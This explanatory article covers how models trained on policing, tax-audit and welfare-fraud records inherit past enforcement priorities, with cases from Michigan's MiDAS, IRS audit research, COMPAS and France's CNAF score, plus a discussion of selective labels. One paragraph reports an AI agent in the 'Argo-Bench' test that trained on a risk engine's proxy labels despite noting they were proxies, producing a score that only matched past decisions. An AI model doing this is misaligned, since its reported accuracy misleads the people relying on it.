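# Training AI on Government Enforcement Records: What Models Inherit from Past Policing, Audits and Benefit Decisions

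## How past enforcement gets into government records

Police forces, tax authorities and welfare agencies record every arrest, audit result and benefit decision as part of their routine work. Agencies in many countries now train statistical models on these records to decide whom to look at next. Police forces that use predictive policing send patrols to places with high scores, tax authorities use models to pick returns for audit, and the Dutch city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients to choose whom to reinvestigate.

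These agencies want to find violations, meaning offences, errors or fraud, whether or not anyone records them. Their data begins later, with a check, which here means any agency inquiry into a person or place, such as a patrol, a traffic stop, an audit or a review of a claim. The resulting record mixes what people did with what officials did about it, and a model can learn either.

### A benefit claim in Michigan

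Kristen Mendyk drew unemployment benefits in Michigan from July 2011 to March 2012. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how she ended up in the state's fraud records. An employer contested her claim, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency investigated her in 2012 and again in 2013. By the second investigation, the agency was using MiDAS, software that looked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. MiDAS could take a case from first flag to penalty without human involvement.

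The agency mailed a questionnaire to an address where Mendyk said she no longer lived, and she did not answer. Under the agency's rules, claimants who did not reply within 10 or 14 days were treated as having knowingly misled the state. Between November 2013 and January 2014, the agency decided three fraud claims against her. The database shows a staff member's user name beside the opening of each case. The later stages are marked "batch", which indicates an automatic change, and they followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless held that an examiner had made the findings. By February 2014 the state was demanding $32,748 from her, including $22,702 in penalties.

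It is less clear whether Mendyk committed fraud than her database row makes it appear. She admitted reporting a wrong amount and said it was a mistake, but in 2017 she signed a consent judgment admitting the fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a mistake, so the row would have been the same either way.

The enforcement process shaped Mendyk's record at three points. An employer's protest brought her to the agency's attention, while a claimant who made the same mistake but had a less watchful employer might have stayed out of the data. The agency's conclusion then came from a rule about unanswered letters. Finally, her file now held an earlier investigation, three fraud findings and a debt. A later model could use any of these as input features, the facts about a person from which it makes its prediction.

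The recorded conclusion also depends on policy. Consultants advised the Michigan agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and to cut the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. They also wanted an examiner to review the software's proposed decisions. The same conduct can therefore be recorded differently before and after a change of management. It is also hard to tell from a list's name why people are on it. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) tested a fraud-review model against later sanctions on US health-care providers. Of the 83 revocations in the test, 27 concerned standards or enrolment rules and only two concerned billing abuse or false information.

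### A drug sale

Suppose two people sell the same drug equally often, one in a heavily patrolled district and the other in a lightly patrolled one. Patrols will encounter the first seller far more often. An officer who sees a sale then decides whether to make an arrest and on what charge. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites evidence from Seattle that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The Seattle researchers could compare these rates because they used surveys and street observation, rather than arrests, to estimate who was delivering drugs.

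Past arrests then become an input to risk tools, which commonly count them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a person's neighbourhood can make a model worse at predicting behaviour, although some designers would include it on the principle that more information cannot hurt. They built synthetic data in which arrests depended on both behaviour and local policing, then trained one model on past arrests alone and another on past arrests plus neighbourhood. The fuller model always predicted future arrests better, but it predicted future behaviour worse where neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. In a heavily policed district, fewer offences produce the same arrest record, so of two people with equal records, the one from that district has probably offended less. The fuller model scores that person higher because another arrest is more likely.

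### The record as a product of three probabilities

Both cases fit one formula. Let x stand for everything on file about a person, let v be 1 if the person committed a violation and 0 if not, and let "recorded" mean that the agency's data lists the person as a violator. If nobody enters the data without a check, then

P(recorded | x) = Σ_v P(violation = v | x) × P(checked | v, x) × P(recorded | checked, v, x)

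where the sum runs over v = 1 and v = 0.

P(violation = v | x) is how common violations are among people with file x, and is usually what the agency hopes to learn. P(checked | v, x) is the chance that officials check a person with that file and violation status. It can be higher for violators because a good tip or an alert officer makes a check more likely. P(recorded | checked, v, x) is the chance that the check ends with a violation on file. For violators, it falls below one when officials miss the violation or choose not to record it.

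The part of the sum with v = 0 covers people whom the agency wrongly records as violators. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings that its computer had made alone, and 44 percent of another 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. About 44,000 of the 62,784 rows were therefore wrong. The agency said most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Many of those rows would be correct if they recorded overpayments instead of fraud, so v is undefined until the violation is specified.

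Invented numbers show what the checking term can do. Two districts have 10,000 residents each, and in both 500 people commit a violation.

- In the first district police check 200 of the violators and record 180. They also check 950 of the other residents and wrongly record 19.
- In the second they check 50 violators and record 45, and check 190 others and wrongly record 4.

The data lists 199 violators in one district and 49 in the other. A model trained on this data would rate the first district about four times as risky as the second, although their true violation rates are equal.

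Adding records from a badly recorded group may not help much if those records are wrong. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data of seven well-known datasets, in some runs deleting members of a disadvantaged group and in others changing their favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Deleting people did less harm than the field generally assumes, and less than changing outcomes when the data also included features that revealed group membership. These errors were artificial, and real enforcement errors are unlikely to be as tidy, but the result is a reason to worry about whether recorded outcomes are correct as well as whether each group is adequately represented.

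### From records to scores

In supervised learning, a computer is given many past cases, each with input features and a known outcome, called the target variable or label. It finds the patterns in the features that best predict the label. The trained model then gives each new case a risk score, which rises with the predicted chance of a positive label, and the agency checks the cases that score above a threshold it has chosen. The scores reflect actual violations only to the extent that the labels do.

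Judging such a model requires comparing the recipients it flags with those who actually committed fraud. The counts below, also invented, describe 10,000 benefit recipients, 200 of whom committed fraud.

| | Committed fraud | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 380 (false positives) | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no violation whom the model flags, here 380 of 9,800, or about 4 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who do have a violation, here 120 of 500, or 24 percent. A model can have a low false positive rate even when most of the people it flags have no violation, because people without violations so heavily outnumber those with them.

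Public accounts often confuse the false positive rate with the share of accusations that are wrong. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's statement that 93 percent of MiDAS's fraud findings were "false-positives", based on a review of over 22,000 of them. That is a share of the people MiDAS accused, so it implies a precision of 7 percent. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of honest claimants MiDAS did not accuse.

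### What an inherited objective is

An inherited objective is a goal or priority of past enforcement that a model pursues because its training data rewarded it, though nobody specified it. The idea predates current AI and also applies outside enforcement. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s wanted help with its many applications and developed a program to sort applicants based on the files of earlier admissions. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had.

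A recent test of an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with tools, resembles the enforcement case. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a simulated delivery company asked the agent to find couriers who stole orders. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, built a model using labels that mostly came from the company's risk engine, which had already removed some couriers. The model scored .932 on later cases, where 1 is a perfect ranking and .5 is chance, but this score measured agreement with the engine's own decisions. A model that reproduces old decisions will do well on any test built from them. The company's data contained better evidence of theft, but the prompt had recommended the risk engine's labels, and the agent's own note called them proxies.

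From outside, a system that applies a bad rule written by a person can look like one that learned from past enforcement records. MiDAS was largely a system of this kind. The agency drew up the "logic trees", a contractor coded them, and the district court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2015 sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, was another. According to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*, the system raised a debt if a person's averaged income did not match what they had declared and they did not respond to a request for information. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the automation "involved a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

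Both systems averaged earnings over time. Someone who earns $3,600 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and nothing afterwards has an average of $277 a week, so a truthful report of no income in week ten looks false. An official can spot this flaw by reading the rule, and can then remove the rule. Gilman contrasts MiDAS with the Dutch systems for childcare benefits and welfare fraud, which had machine-learning elements and tried to predict from past data what kind of person would commit fraud. In those systems, the enforcement priority comes from thousands of weighted examples and isn't written in any line of code.

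One of these kinds of failure can lead to the other, however. If Michigan had trained a model on its MiDAS findings, the rule about unanswered questionnaires would have kept affecting people after its repeal. The model would have learned to flag people who miss letters as fraudulent, such as those who have moved house or stopped logging in to an old account.

Recorded rates can also differ between groups because their behaviour differs. If one group commits a violation more often, P(violation = v | x) differs, and a model that tracks that difference has inherited nothing from past enforcement. Records alone cannot show whether a gap comes from behaviour or enforcement. A recorded rate of 2 percent could mean that 10 percent of people offend and one in five of them are caught, or that 4 percent offend and half are caught. The direction of enforcement bias can also vary by offence. *The Measure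 and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that counting drug arrests may bias risk estimates, but also cites evidence that white offenders are somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. Separating behaviour from enforcement therefore requires outside evidence, such as the Seattle surveys, for each offence.

### The case for using the records anyway

Enforcement records are often the only data available. Nobody observes every drug sale or false claim, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending because unreported crime never reaches an administrative file. An agency that refused to learn from its records would still have to choose whom to check, and would mostly rely on the judgement of the same staff who produced them. Staff judgement can also be wrong. Michigan's 44 percent reversal rate applies to cases that had gone to an investigator,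 although software had started those cases.

Some experts go further and argue that bias is easier to correct in a model than in people. In evidence collected in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, Professor Anton van den Hengel argued that you can ask a machine how biased it is and get a true answer, which you can't do with people. Monash University also told the inquiry that bias in AI systems is easier to identify and quicker to remedy. The ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society replied that attempts to control bias in outputs have not yet proven effective, and that even the largest technology companies struggle with it.

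Van den Hengel's argument seems right but incomplete. One can run a model on a million files in an afternoon, which is impossible with a caseworker. But the test is only as reliable as the outcome used to judge the model. In the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, anyone who tested the models against arrests would have picked the one that was worse at predicting behaviour. Comparing a model fairly with the officials it replaces requires some cases whose outcomes depend on neither.

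## Choosing what the model should predict

Through its National Research Program, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects taxpayers at random, rather than by a model or an official's suspicion, and checks their returns almost line by line. A model trained on these audits does not learn whom auditors used to suspect. It can still inherit an old enforcement priority, because someone must choose which audit result to use as the target variable. The target could be whether a return contains an error, how large the error is, or whether it concerns income, a deduction or a benefit paid through the tax system.

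A classification model predicts whether something happened, and a regression model predicts an amount. Suppose an agency can audit only one of three taxpayers. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Part that is overclaimed credit | Expected error | Expected overclaimed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | 80% | $500 | $500 | $400 | $400 |
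| Separated parent | 50% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Builder | 20% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $400 |

The expected error is the chance of an error multiplied by its size. A classification model that predicts whether a return contains an error selects the waiter for audit. A regression model that predicts the total error selects the builder, and one that predicts only overclaimed credits selects the parent. Every probability in the table is correct, so better data would not settle whom to audit.

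Costs can change the order again. Suppose the agency can settle the waiter's and the parent's cases by letter for $25 each, but needs $400 of an examiner's time to check the builder's books. Its expected return per dollar spent is then $16 for the waiter, $60 for the parent and $10 for the builder.

### Whether there is an error, or how large it is

The IRS has used classification models to help select returns since the 1970s. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested how more modern models would change the distribution of audits by income. They used about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and kept a quarter for testing. Each model could select the 0.644 percent of taxpayers it ranked highest. That matched the period's average audit rate and came to about 1.1 million returns a year. The classification models predicted whether a taxpayer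 had understated tax by more than $200.

| Model | What it predicts | Understated tax found per year | Audits finding no error above $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether there is an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Whether there is an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | Size of the error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |
| Perfect knowledge | Size of the error | $29.40 billion | 0% |

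Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method close to the one the IRS has historically used, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest classifier did very well on the target it was trained to predict, with a precision of 96.5 percent. But it found half as much money as linear discriminant analysis and selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. The random audits showed that errors become more common as income rises and are largest, on average, in the top tenth.

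Black and colleagues suggest that this happens because errors on lower and middle incomes are easier to predict. When the number of audits is limited, a classifier selects the cases where an error is most likely, however small the sums. Switching the random forest to predicting dollar amounts found more than three times as much money and moved audits towards high earners. Audit rates by income came close to those under perfect knowledge, although only 23 percent of the individual selections were the same.

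Changing the target also increased the number of audits that found no significant error. At 1.1 million audits, a no-error share of 23.3 percent is about 262,000 people a year, compared with about 39,000 under the classifier. An agency that cares most about leaving compliant people alone could reasonably prefer the classifier.

The researchers also tried keeping the classifier and adding fairness rules. One rule required that people with errors face the same chance of an audit in every income group, and that the same hold for people without errors. It cut the money found to $0.53 billion. Another required that audit rates never fall as income rises. That cost only about $50 million, but the model met the rule by giving every group from the fourth income tenth upward the same audit rate. Changing the target improved both revenue and the balance between income groups more than either rule did.

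Random audits miss some evasion by high earners, so labels based on them probably understate the errors in those earners' tax returns.

### Which errors count

The IRS knows each taxpayer's reported income but does not collect data on race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, had to estimate it before they could compare audit rates. They worked with about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. For each return they took the filer's first name f, surname s and neighbourhood g, and looked up how common each is among Black and non-Black people in census and mortgage data. Bayes' rule then gives

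P(Black | f, s, g) = P(f | Black) × P(s | Black) × P(g | Black) × P(Black) / T

where T is the sum of the product above the line and the same product for non-Black people. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each group, which is unlikely to be strictly true.

The team used these probabilities to make two estimates of the gap in audit rates. The weighted estimate counts a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability as seven-tenths of a Black taxpayer and three-tenths of a non-Black one. It is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability. The regression estimate fits a straight line to audit rates against probability and takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. It is too high if names and neighbourhoods common among Black people are also associated with more audits for another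 reason, such as low income.

When both conditions hold, the true gap must lie between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers whose North Carolina voter records stated their race, and both held for taxpayers as a whole. The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a ratio of 2.9, while the regression estimate gave a ratio of 4.7. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) kept this range in the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

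Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that is refundable, so claimants receive a payment if it exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS audited about 1.4 percent of EITC claimants and 0.3 percent of other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. In the researchers' preferred breakdown, that difference in claiming explains only about a fifth of the gap. At least 70 percent arises among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited about 3 percent of Black claimants and 1 percent of others. These shares depend on the method, and the alternatives attribute between 32 and 83 percent of the gap to audits among claimants. The 78 percent figure in *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is now one of those alternatives.

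Unequal treatment of identical returns probably does not explain the gap, because software selects most of the EITC returns to audit and race is not an input. Differences in the amount of unreported tax do not explain it either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often within every band of underreporting.

The researchers then used randomly audited EITC claimants as a test population. They held the audit rate at 1.45 percent and changed the target. In the table, "true" means ranking people by what the random audit found, which no agency could know in advance.

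| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the same type of model, trained on the same random audits, predicts all unreported tax instead of overclaimed credits.

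This happens because Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different errors. Large overclaims of credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and such errors appeared on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues think marriage rates are part of the explanation, because the rules stop an unmarried partner from claiming the other partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest total errors come from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit. The credit is also capped, at $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children, whereas there is no limit on how much income a person can hide.

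Predicting the dollar amount of an error, rather than whether there was one, had no consistent effect on the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an error exceeded $100. Compared with the dollar model, the classifier selected relatively more Black claimants when the target was total unreported tax and relatively fewer when it was overclaimed credits. The choice between classification and regression, which mattered so much for income groups, therefore cannot by itself explain the racial gap, and the choice of which errors to count matters more.

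The IRS keeps its selection formula confidential, so the conclusion that it pursued overclaimed credits rests on indirect evidence. Government documents describe the main EITC selection programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The researchers' credit model, built from largely the same information, also produced almost the same gap as the real audits. The priority has a political history. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. Anyone who now trains a model to predict "credit disallowed", because that is the outcome on file, adopts the enforcement priority behind that agreement.

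Prediction errors added to the gap created by the choice of target. Selecting on predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, compared with 1.08 for selecting on true overclaims. The IRS uses birth certificates to judge whether a child belongs on a return. The father's details were missing for 54 percent of children on Black claimants' returns and 37 percent of those on other claimants' returns, which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to his claim.

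### The case for a narrower target

Tax agencies have reasons to pursue credits separately. The government pays out refundable credits, so an audit before payment can stop a loss that would be hard to recover. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper share of refundable credit payments rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The federal government also designates the EITC and two other credits as programmes at high risk of improper payment.

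The choice of what to predict also affects how much audits cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS says limited resources have forced it to focus on simple, cost-effective audits, such as those done by letter. Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of examining an EITC return at $369.70 if it has substantial business income and $23.09 if it does not. Selecting returns by total unreported tax would raise the share of audited returns with such income from 3 to 93 percent and increase examination costs almost tenfold. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of examiners would have to audit fewer people.

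Black and colleagues reached a similar result when they replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million. Auditing people in order of predicted dollars used up the budget on expensive cases and found $2.2 billion, while following the classifier's ranking found $3.7 billion. They could find much more by ranking people by predicted return divided by the cost of the audit. That rule sent nearly all audits to people on low incomes, whichever model made the predictions.

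These arguments justify some audits of credit claims, but they do not show that the IRS should choose which EITC claimants to audit based on overclaimed credits. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, so the IRS must carry out some research audits. Elzayn and colleagues point out that this requirement does not directly limit how far the IRS can change the number of ordinary EITC audits, and that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other errors.

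Letter audits also cost little partly because the IRS can treat a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 percent of EITC letter audits went against the taxpayer because the taxpayer didn't reply, the mail couldn't be delivered or the reply was insufficient. As with Michigan's unanswered questionnaires, some of the apparent yield may come from eligible people who never answered. If so, an agency that ranks people by yield per dollar will prioritise auditing those least able to deal with its letters.

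### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged racial disparities in EITC audit selection, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025). In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that September, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings and reported a first round of changes to case selection. Its tests suggested that the changes would narrow the gap and increase the expected return on each audit. Werfel also announced that the IRS would substantially cut letter audits of refundable credits starting in October 2023.

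The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes a further case-selection problem that had little to do with the model. The IRS had been taking a fixed number of cases from each stream of returns. Many EITC claimants file early, and returns that arrive late in the season look very different, so a fixed quota could fill with unproductive cases. The agency now selects the most productive cases as the stream changes. It has also adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live and piloted two alternative methods of selecting EITC cases.

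TIGTA's August 2025 review describes fewer letter audits, modified selection and more outreach to claimants. An agency could make most of these changes without altering what its model predicts. Because the IRS does not publish its selection formula, outsiders cannot tell how much the prediction target has changed. Despite the changes, Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that audits still concentrate on the two ends of the income scale and that middle earners are the least likely to be audited.

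Staffing may now shape IRS audits as much as the formula does. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit collections fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. Having fewer skilled examiners makes cheap letter audits more attractive, regardless of what the agency thinks the model should predict. The IRS also has hundreds of uses for AI, and Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that it has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

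### Re-arrest in place of reoffending

Random audits let a tax agency observe most errors. Criminal courts have no equivalent, so developers of risk tools commonly use a new arrest or charge as a proxy for a new offence. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, ProPublica, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with new charges over the following two years. Among people who faced no new charge, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

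Both sides relied on what police and prosecutors had recorded. An invented case shows how much that can distort the comparison. Two groups of 1,000 people each leave jail, and 400 in each group reoffend. Police arrest 240 of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 120 in the other. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 800 people who reoffend. Judged against arrests, it would have 160 false positives among the 760 people without a new arrest in the heavily policed group, a rate of 21 percent. In the other group it would have 280 among 880, or 32 percent. A tool that makes no mistakes would therefore look inaccurate and biased against the group that police watch less.

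The same arithmetic can hide a real bias. As in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulation, a tool that rated the heavily policed group as twice as risky would fit these arrest records very well. Restricting the label to offences that victims usually report may reduce the influence of patrols, but a court would still need to know how often such reports lead to an arrest, and for whom.

### Overpayment in the French family-benefit score

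France's national family-benefit fund, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households and uses a model to help choose some of them for checks. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the version in use since January 2026 predicts overpayments of more than €600 over six months. This target does not distinguish an overpayment of €610 from one of €6,000, or fraud from an honest mistake.

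CNAF says that its checks can also uncover money owed to claimants, but the score does not predict underpayment. According to the complaint against the earlier version, published by Amnesty International (2024), a score closer to 1 means a higher probability of overpayment. An underpaid household therefore gets priority only if it also resembles overpaid households.

The designers left out nationality, gender, address and information about earlier checks or disputes. They kept income relative to the minimum wage and the number of times a household has moved on or off the RSA, France's minimum-income benefit. Both probably predict overpayment well, because every change in income or entitlement is another chance to pay the wrong amount. So a model with this target is likely to direct checks towards people with low or unstable incomes, even without the most sensitive variables.

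CNAF names its own information system and monthly income data as the model's sources, but does not state how it chose the training cases. If they came from random checks, the main concern is what the model was trained to predict. If they came from earlier targeted checks, the model may also have learned whom the fund used to suspect. Either way, the model's practical effect is limited, because it identified the cases for 6.5 percent of the 2.5 million checks that staff made on documents or in person in 2024, and an official decides whether each check goes ahead.

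A coalition of organisations is challenging the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal CNAF study from 2025 found that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) later told the court that the study covered both the old model and its replacement. The case was still open in February 2026, and the plaintiffs expected a public hearing that spring, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

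### Questions to ask of a proposed target

Someone who has to approve a model can put these questions to its developers before any training begins:

- What event turns a case into a positive label? If an unanswered letter is enough, the agency should separate those cases from violations that an official confirmed with evidence.
- Which violations does the label leave out, and who commits them?
- Does the size of the violation matter? If there is a threshold, the developers should show how the list of selected people changes when they raise or lower it.
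- Would the model notice an error that harmed the person, such as an unpaid benefit?
- Does a law require this priority, or did the agency choose it? The developers should be able to cite the provision, or name the official who made the choice and the date.
- How much of the expected return comes from checks being cheap, and would the ranking survive if people had more help in replying?
- Who would face a check under a different target? Developers can train several versions on the same cases, preferably random checks, and compare the people selected, the violations found and the number of compliant people disturbed.

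## Finding out who was checked

The IRS researchers could compare targets fairly because random audits had shown them what was wrong with each return. Most agencies do few or no random checks. Their training data covers only people whom somebody had a reason to check, and they have no outcomes for anyone else. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues explain the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), researchers have written about a closely related problem in medicine, called "verification bias", since at least 1983. Doctors order the definitive test for selected patients, often those who already look ill, so estimates of how well a cheaper test works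 come from an unusual group.

### When selection distorts a model

An agency wants to know P(violation | x), the chance of a violation given everything in file x. A model trained only on checked cases estimates P(violation | x, checked) instead, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out. Bayes' rule connects the two:

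odds among checked people with file x = odds among all people with file x × P(checked | violation, x) / P(checked | no violation, x)

The odds are the chance of a violation divided by the chance of none, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. The fraction at the end, called the selection ratio here, measures how many times as likely officials are to check a violator as a compliant person with the same file.

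If the selection ratio is 1 for everyone, the checked cases give the right answer. Random checks guarantee this, but some non-random checks also work. For example, if an agency checks people twice as often when their rent has risen, it can still learn from the results, provided the rent increase is among the model's inputs and nothing else about the person influenced who was checked.

If the ratio is 4 for everyone, all the scores are too high but their order is right, so an agency that checks the top tenth would pick the same people as it would with accurate scores. The ranking goes wrong when the ratio differs between kinds of people, which can happen when neighbours report one group more than another, or when caseworkers act on a suspicion they never write down.

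De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that every kind of person must also have some chance of being checked. Some defendants in New Hampshire are ineligible for release, such as those arrested for murder, so no dataset shows what they would have done outside jail. A tax office that never audits farmers has the same gap in its records. Its model will still score farmers, but only by extending patterns found among other people.

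The usual correction weights each checked case by 1 / P(checked | x). A checked person from a group with a one-in-ten chance of being checked then counts as ten people. This corrects an uneven mix of cases, but it cannot help for groups with no chance of being checked, and it fails where officials acted on information missing from the file.

### One population, three datasets

Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 members each, and 20 percent of each group commit a violation. Every check is accurate. The only things that vary are whom officials check and what the agency does with people it did not check.

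| Version | Checks in A | Checks in B | People in the dataset | Recorded rate, A | Recorded rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 3,000 at random | 1,000 at random | Everyone, with unchecked people counted as clean | 6% | 2% |
| (b) | 3,000 at random | 1,000 at random | Checked people only | 20% | 20% |
| (c) | 1,000 on tips | 1,000 at random | Checked people only | 50% | 20% |

In version (a), officials find 600 violators in A and 200 in B, and the agency divides both numbers by 10,000. As with the two police districts, A looks riskier only because officials checked more of its members. Dropping the unchecked people, as in version (b), removes this bias, though B's rate is then less certain because it rests on fewer cases.

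Version (c) also leaves out unchecked people, but this time doing so does not help. Half the tips are right, so 500 of the 1,000 people checked in A have a violation. The selection ratio is 4 in A and 1 in B. Weighting the cases by how often officials checked each group would change nothing, because they checked a tenth of each.

An analyst cannot tell from the recorded rates which version produced them. A dataset with 50 percent violations in A and 20 percent in B could come from version (c), or from random checks of groups whose true rates are 50 and 20 percent. Equal recorded rates are just as ambiguous. If only 6 percent of B committed violations and officials checked B on tips with a selection ratio of 4, B's recorded rate would again be about 20 percent. If the agency had kept no field recording who was checked, even the data from version (a) could be a complete and accurate account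 of two groups with true rates of 6 and 2 percent.

In version (c), officials know of 500 violators in A and know nothing about 9,000 of its members, so A's true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. If nobody knows that B's checks were random, B's rate could be anywhere from 2 to 92 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the data does not show which group has the higher rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies a harder version of this question, namely how much accuracy an agency must give up to treat groups more equally. Without assumptions about selection, the paper also obtains only a range of answers. It gets a single answer by assuming that selection depends only on recorded attributes and that everyone has some chance of selection.

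Fairness tests have the same problem. Officials in version (a) catch 30 percent of A's violators and only 10 percent of B's. But they catch every violator among the people they check in both groups, so a test limited to those people would show no gap. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove more generally in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among the observed cases do not guarantee equal results in the population.

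### What can be learned about unchecked people

Differences in how readily officials act can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used such differences between New York City judges. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 percent of them, so the outcome was missing for the rest. Judges also saw things the data left out, such as a defendant's demeanour and clothes.

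Cases mostly went to whichever judge was working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges therefore released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the court recorded what those people did. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and let a model choose which of them to jail, beginning with those at the highest predicted risk. They compared this with the decisions of the stricter judges, who had jailed an extra 13.0 percent of defendants and cut failures to appear in court by 18.7 percent. The model could have achieved the same cut by jailing an extra 6.3 percent.

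That comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. The paper's better-known estimate is that a model could cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people. This estimate does require such guesses, because the model would release some people whom judges had detained. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They found similar patterns even under fairly extreme assumptions about the influence of unrecorded factors.

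In a welfare or tax office, the official who checks the most cases is the counterpart of the lenient judge, because that official's files show what colleagues would have missed. The method works only if the office assigns cases more or less by chance, for example by rota, and it cannot show anything about people whom no official would check. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines what can be learned in general from differences between decision-makers, and describes the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong. When cases are assigned by chance, the method can improve a model as well as test it. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the assignment of New York judges to correct for missing outcomes, and reports more accurate predictions without discrimination between Black and white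 defendants.

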